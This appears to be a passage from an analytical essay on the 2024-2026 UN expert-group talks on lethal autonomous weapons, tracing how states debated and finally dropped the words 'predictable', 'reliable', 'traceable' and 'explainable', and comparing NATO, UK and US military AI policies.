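A case against the people who sent the drone would not depend much on understanding its recogniser, because they reportedly chose to attack a petrol station. Unless the station was a military objective, that is strong evidence of an intentional attack on a civilian object, which is a war crime under the Rome Statute whether or not anyone dies. Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in 2025, so the court could take up the case even though Russia is not a member.

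The published accounts do not identify who wrote the drone's list of target types, who ordered the launch, or what those people had learned from earlier tests. Russia presumably holds any records of this. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia asked in Geneva two months later for the deletion of a draft paragraph requiring states to have effective mechanisms for investigating possible violations. Its delegate called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs.

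## What states have written into rules so far

The paragraph on investigations that Russia wanted to delete was part of a draft that the expert group in Geneva had been writing since 2024. The group had to agree on "elements of an instrument", meaning possible contents of a future treaty or of something weaker. It works by consensus, so any of the 128 states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a sentence. Over those three years the group added the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" to the draft, removed them, restored them and removed them again. Some of the governments that resisted these words in Geneva have accepted very similar ones in documents that they interpret and enforce themselves.

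### Which weapons the draft covers

Governments agreed in 2013 to hold the first expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They still had no common definition in 2024, when the expert group's Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text", a draft he revised as the talks went on.

The 18 December 2025 version of the expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) defines an autonomous weapon much as the ICRC does, as one that can find and attack a target without a human operator intervening. A weapon meets this definition even if a person has set the target's parameters, so the farmland munition qualifies although its commander has set it to look for armoured vehicles.

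Governments also argued about the word "lethal". SIPRI reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping it, while most states wanted to delete it. The December text keeps the word but adds that a weapon still counts if an army can use it merely to injure people or damage objects.

A later dispute concerned weapons that people send against a group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch put an interpretation on record shortly before the group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. Under that interpretation, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers designed it for. A "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If they have chosen only a category, and the system decides which objects in it to attack,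 the definition covers the system.

Suppose a reconnaissance drone has filmed six tanks in a wood, and the commander sends the munition to attack those six. It seems a government lawyer could call them a specific group and conclude that the munition, used this way, is not an autonomous weapon. But its recogniser would still have to tell the six tanks from anything else that had driven into the wood since the drone filmed them, so the commander would need to know just as much about its mistakes as if the definition applied.

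### Out in December, back in July

Earlier versions of the rolling text called for all four qualities, but the December version contains none of the four words. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that participants in a January online consultation noticed that the earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing.

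The December text kept much of the substance. It would ban the use of autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It asks states to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. It also asks for interfaces that people can understand.

Under the most relevant clause, states should ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood by" testing, including realistic simulations, and by guidance and training for operators and the chain of command. These are methods, and the clause does not directly state who must understand the weapon. The reference to training implies that operators and commanders should understand something, but the draft does not specify what each of them has to know. If a tester discovers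 that low sun causes recognition errors, it is not clear whether that is enough for the weapon to be "understood" or whether the commander has to know this too.

In March, Stop Killer Robots objected in *Box IV* (2026), arguing that people's understanding of a weapon's effects depends on the four missing qualities. A new draft, circulated on 7 July according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), restored all four in paragraph 39(c). The group discussed the passage, numbered 40(c) on the delegates' screens, on 2 September. By then In den Bosch had removed the qualifier "adequate", which some delegations found ambiguous, and had made clear that a weapon's effects should be predictable as well as its operation.

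### What each word was for

Pakistan's delegate said that predictability and reliability support the judgement made before an attack, while traceability and explainability support the investigation after it. On this account, the four words connect the draft's rules on human control with its rules on accountability, and neither set of rules would work without them.

Brazil divided the terms in the same way and traced the first two to existing law, which requires attackers to anticipate and limit the effects of their weapons. Italy said explainability is also useful before any strike, because people who understand how a system reaches an outcome can look for its biases and correct them. That applies to the recogniser that learned to detect mud, so it seems a mistake to treat explainability only as a tool for investigators.

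The critics had different complaints, as the United Nations transcript of that morning shows:

- Russia said it did not know what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. It offered to help define them, but found it hard to accept them without definitions.
- The United Arab Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability. It noted that nobody had agreed on technical or legal definitions, and did not want the terms to become absolute technical requirements.
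- India could work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about the other two, because it did not know what they would entail for weapon design.
- China wanted to delete everything except "reliable", so that states could take account of their own circumstances.
- Israel was concerned about "explainable" and "traceable", and thought that requiring predictable effects might demand more certainty than the law does.

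None of these five objected to reliability. Any army wants weapons that work, and it can test their reliability itself without showing anyone how they work. Ukraine, which was using AI-guided weapons in a war at the time, told the group that any responsible user would want a system to be both reliable and predictable, and called this common sense.

The complaint about definitions is partly justified. "Explainable" could mean that an engineer can account for a score, that a commander can say what triggers the weapon, or that an army can tell a farmer's family why it struck, and each meaning would lead to a very different design. But armies already apply legal terms as loose as "feasible" and "excessive". Norway similarly said that nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept, and that the group was only collecting starting points for later work.

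Israel went further and asked the group to remove the word "anticipated" from the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects. It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess expected harm using the available information, and does not separately require that it be possible to anticipate a weapon's effects. A commander still needs some way to form an expectation, even though unexpected things often happen in battle. The draft asked only for as much anticipation as the law requires, which should already have met Israel's concern about surprises.

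### How predictable is predictable enough?

Türkiye wanted "adequately" put back before "predictable" and "reliable". It said absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn, and that without the qualifier the text might seem to require a guarantee nobody can give for any complex system, including one that people operate. France wanted the same word before "predictable, explainable and traceable", because complete explainability may not always be possible or necessary. Singapore and Japan supported a qualifier. Norway thought it unnecessary, since nobody reading the text in good faith would take it to demand certainty, but was willing to consider it.

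Türkiye is right that no test can show an error rate of zero. But "adequately" alone does not specify what the predictability must be adequate for. A procurement official might think a recogniser adequately predictable if it performs well on average over a year, but the commander needs to know how it will perform this afternoon.

Australia came closest to settling how well people must understand these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, it said a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with the law. On that reading, a commander could ask whether the available information would help them decide about a particular attack. An average error rate would often not be enough, because the commander could not use it to decide whether to wait for midday light.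 Error rates broken down by vehicle type and lighting might be enough, even if nobody could explain an individual score.

### What "traceable" means

The United Kingdom pointed out that "traceable" in technical documents generally means that people can track and reconstruct a system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. Delegates were using it to mean that a weapon could be traced back to the person accountable for it. Because the technical meaning is close to explainability, the British delegate suggested keeping only "explainable". Under this proposal, a weapon's performance, behaviour and outputs should be explainable to those who make decisions about developing and using it.

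Naming those people was a real improvement. The other proposals for the clause mostly left open who should receive the explanation.

Dropping "traceable" would have been a loss, though, because investigators can learn a lot from a munition's records even if nobody can explain its score. Even if the recogniser is explainable, they need its records to explain what it did.

The word "traceable" is easily misunderstood. India had reservations about it, but in the same speech proposed that states ensure "proper tracing and record keeping" of weapons throughout their life cycle, to keep them away from terrorists. India was talking about tracing where a weapon has gone, while an investigator wants to trace what the weapon did, which requires different records.

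### Keeping the substance without the words

Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, thought the worry about unclear terms was valid. To get past the deadlock, it suggested writing the content of the four words into other parts of the draft instead of listing them in one place. The draft already contained much of that content. The ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate covers predictability, the provisions on testing and biased data cover reliability, and the clauses about understanding a weapon's effects, capabilities and limitations cover explainability.

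Traceability had the weakest support elsewhere in the text. Utrecht therefore proposed adding a sentence to the paragraph on investigations, saying that states should keep enough records, "such as operational logs", to recount and review how the weapon functioned. The delegate argued that this sentence would preserve the substance even if the group could not agree on 40(c).

This was probably the best proposal of the day. A duty to keep logs is easier to check than a duty to make weapons "traceable". Engineers know how to design weapons that keep logs, and an inspector can see whether the logs exist. The duty would help less with a munition that destroys itself while out of radio contact, unless its launcher's records counted as sufficient.

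The proposal is less convincing on explainability. Replacing "explainable" with clauses about understanding would still require functional understanding, but would no longer require an explanation of why the system acted as it did. That would satisfy those who think commanders only need to foresee a weapon's effects, but anyone who thinks people are owed the reasons for a particular strike would see it as a concession.

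### The last two days

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. The passage, numbered 39(c) again because he had deleted another paragraph, no longer included "explainable" but kept "reliable", "predictable" and "traceable". Chile recorded its concern that the draft had not kept explainability on a par with the other three, though it was ready to join a consensus. Pakistan, Austria and Peru also regretted the removal, according to the United Nations transcript.

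Nottingham University answered the complaint about definitions by offering some. They run roughly as follows:

- Traceability means recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
- Reliability is the probability that the weapon will function correctly and have the effects people anticipate.
- Predictability means being able to anticipate reliably what it will do under foreseeable conditions of use.
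- Explainability means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.

The first two definitions are fairly precise, and an engineer could start work on them. The definition of explainability doesn't specify who has to understand an output, or whether understanding it includes knowing why the system produced it. But the definitions were at least a start on the work Russia had said it was willing to do, and they arrived with about a day left.

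The United States now said it would prefer to delete the passage but was willing to work on the concepts if others wanted to keep them. It also wanted the surrounding paragraphs tied more clearly to compliance with the law. Israel supported deletion and singled out the word "traceable". Pakistan, Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru wanted to keep the passage in some form. Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with the law without being able to predict and anticipate a weapon's effects. Ireland wanted to keep the words so that later negotiators could take them up. Türkiye noticed that "adequately" was back before "reliable" but not before "predictable", and asked for a qualifier there too. In den Bosch set the passage aside for further work.

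Another change in the revised draft attracted much less attention. States had been supposed to ensure that a weapon's capabilities and effects "are understood", but now they would have to ensure only that these "can be understood". The American proposal of the previous day had used the same words. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, In den Bosch explained that understanding itself is difficult to ensure.

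The change from "are understood" to "can be understood" matters because the old wording also implied something about the people who use the weapon, while the new wording describes only the weapon. For example, anyone who opens the annex of test results can understand the recogniser's weakness in low sun. If a commander launches the weapon without ever opening the annex, the weapon still meets the new wording but would arguably fail the old one. Armies routinely test and certify people, and pilots who fail the examination do not fly, though no government can guarantee that every officer understands every weapon.

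### What the group adopted

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removes the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also drops references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and refers only to international humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to provisions that had wide support.

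The requirement of understanding remained in the weaker form. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said that measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The report also includes a definition, restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures on responsibility and accountability.

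Three of the words disappeared between Thursday afternoon and Friday night. Most of the bargaining took place in informal sessions, and the formal transcripts do not show who gave up what. I find it a little surprising that "reliable" was also dropped, since none of the passage's critics had objected to that word by name. The group may have found it easier to drop the whole passage than to agree on which words to keep.

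In den Bosch does not mention operational logs in his summary or in his account of the revised draft, in which he had cut the paragraph on investigations to what he called its essence. If the sentence about logs did not make it into the report, traceability lost the most of the four, because almost nothing else in the draft provided for it.

Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute. Before states adopted the text by consensus, Türkiye had stated for the record that it was joining on the understanding that the text created no new obligations and did not require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Investigators might want these after a strike, so a government that shares Türkiye's reading could accept the whole report and still refuse to hand them over.

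### Two more years

The report, which was not a treaty, recommended that the convention's members endorse the elements and decide how to continue at their review conference in November 2026. The conference gave the expert group two years, until 2028, to develop an instrument. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group is also to recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the convention.

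Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, that the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate because some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries at the conference wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. The UN secretary-general had asked for a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before.

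The choice of verb matters less than the consensus rule. Even if governments had agreed to "negotiate", the same few states could still have blocked wording they disliked. A treaty outside the convention could use stronger language, as the ban on anti-personnel mines did, but the states that objected in Geneva, including several of the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons, would probably stay out of it.

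The four words could still return, because Ireland and Norway both described the elements as material for later negotiators to build on. An instrument that develops the elements would have to settle how to ensure that a weapon "can be understood". Negotiators could use the definitions from Nottingham and the sentence on logs from Utrecht to settle this.

### Rules that armed forces set for themselves

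Governments have been much more willing to use this vocabulary outside the UN talks. In 2021, the defence ministers of NATO, whose members include the United States and Türkiye, adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI, including one called "Explainability and Traceability". Under that principle, AI applications should be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review and validation by NATO or its member states. Under a separate principle on reliability, they should have explicit, well-defined uses and be tested within those uses throughout their life.

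The United Kingdom has gone into more detail in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive that puts the department's ethical principles for AI into practice. One principle, understanding, requires that "relevant individuals" appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. The understanding required depends on the person's job, and may include a system's purpose, where not to use it, and how it can fail. The principles allow for machine learning that is hard to explain fully. Auditors may examine either the system or its outputs, as long as the people formally responsible are satisfied.

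The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though it is not legally binding. It asks states to train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to "sufficiently understand" its capabilities and limitations, so that they can make judgements that fit the context and avoid automation bias. It also asks for methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation that the relevant defence personnel can inspect and audit, but it does not ask for explainable outputs.

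| Rules | Who must understand | What they must understand | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles | Not specified | AI applications, to an appropriate degree | NATO or national reviewers and certifiers |
| UK directive JSP 936 | Relevant individuals, according to their role | The system and its outputs, including limits and failures | Project teams and responsible senior officers within defence |
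| Political Declaration | People who use military AI or approve its use | Its capabilities and limitations | Defence personnel, with senior officials overseeing high-consequence uses |

For the farmland munition, the British rule seems the most useful. A commander who did not know about the low sun would lack understanding that the job clearly requires, and the army could not excuse this by saying that someone else knew. NATO's rule would also help, because sending the munition over ground unlike that in its tests would fall outside its well-defined use. The Declaration would cover the officer who approved the launch as well as the operator at the screen, which matters because the person who approves an autonomous attack may be the last one with a real choice about it.

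These documents weaken the argument that words like "explainable" are too obscure for states to accept, since the United States has used that word in its own directive on autonomous weapons. But a government can consistently accept a word in a policy and reject it in a treaty. It can interpret its own policy, grant exceptions and rewrite it when a new administration arrives. With a treaty, other states could hold it to the text, and judges might one day decide what "explainable" means. Türkiye's position was more straightforwardly consistent, because the "adequately" it asked for in Geneva serves the same purpose as NATO's "appropriately".

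The same freedom makes the policies less reliable for anyone outside the armed forces. In all three documents, the people who check whether someone understands a weapon work for the governments that use it, or for their alliance. They may check very carefully, and they can see test data that no foreign inspector would be shown. But the documents don't give other governments, or the family of a farmer killed in a harvester, a right to see the result. Even under Utrecht's sentence on logs, states would have kept the records to review their own weapons.
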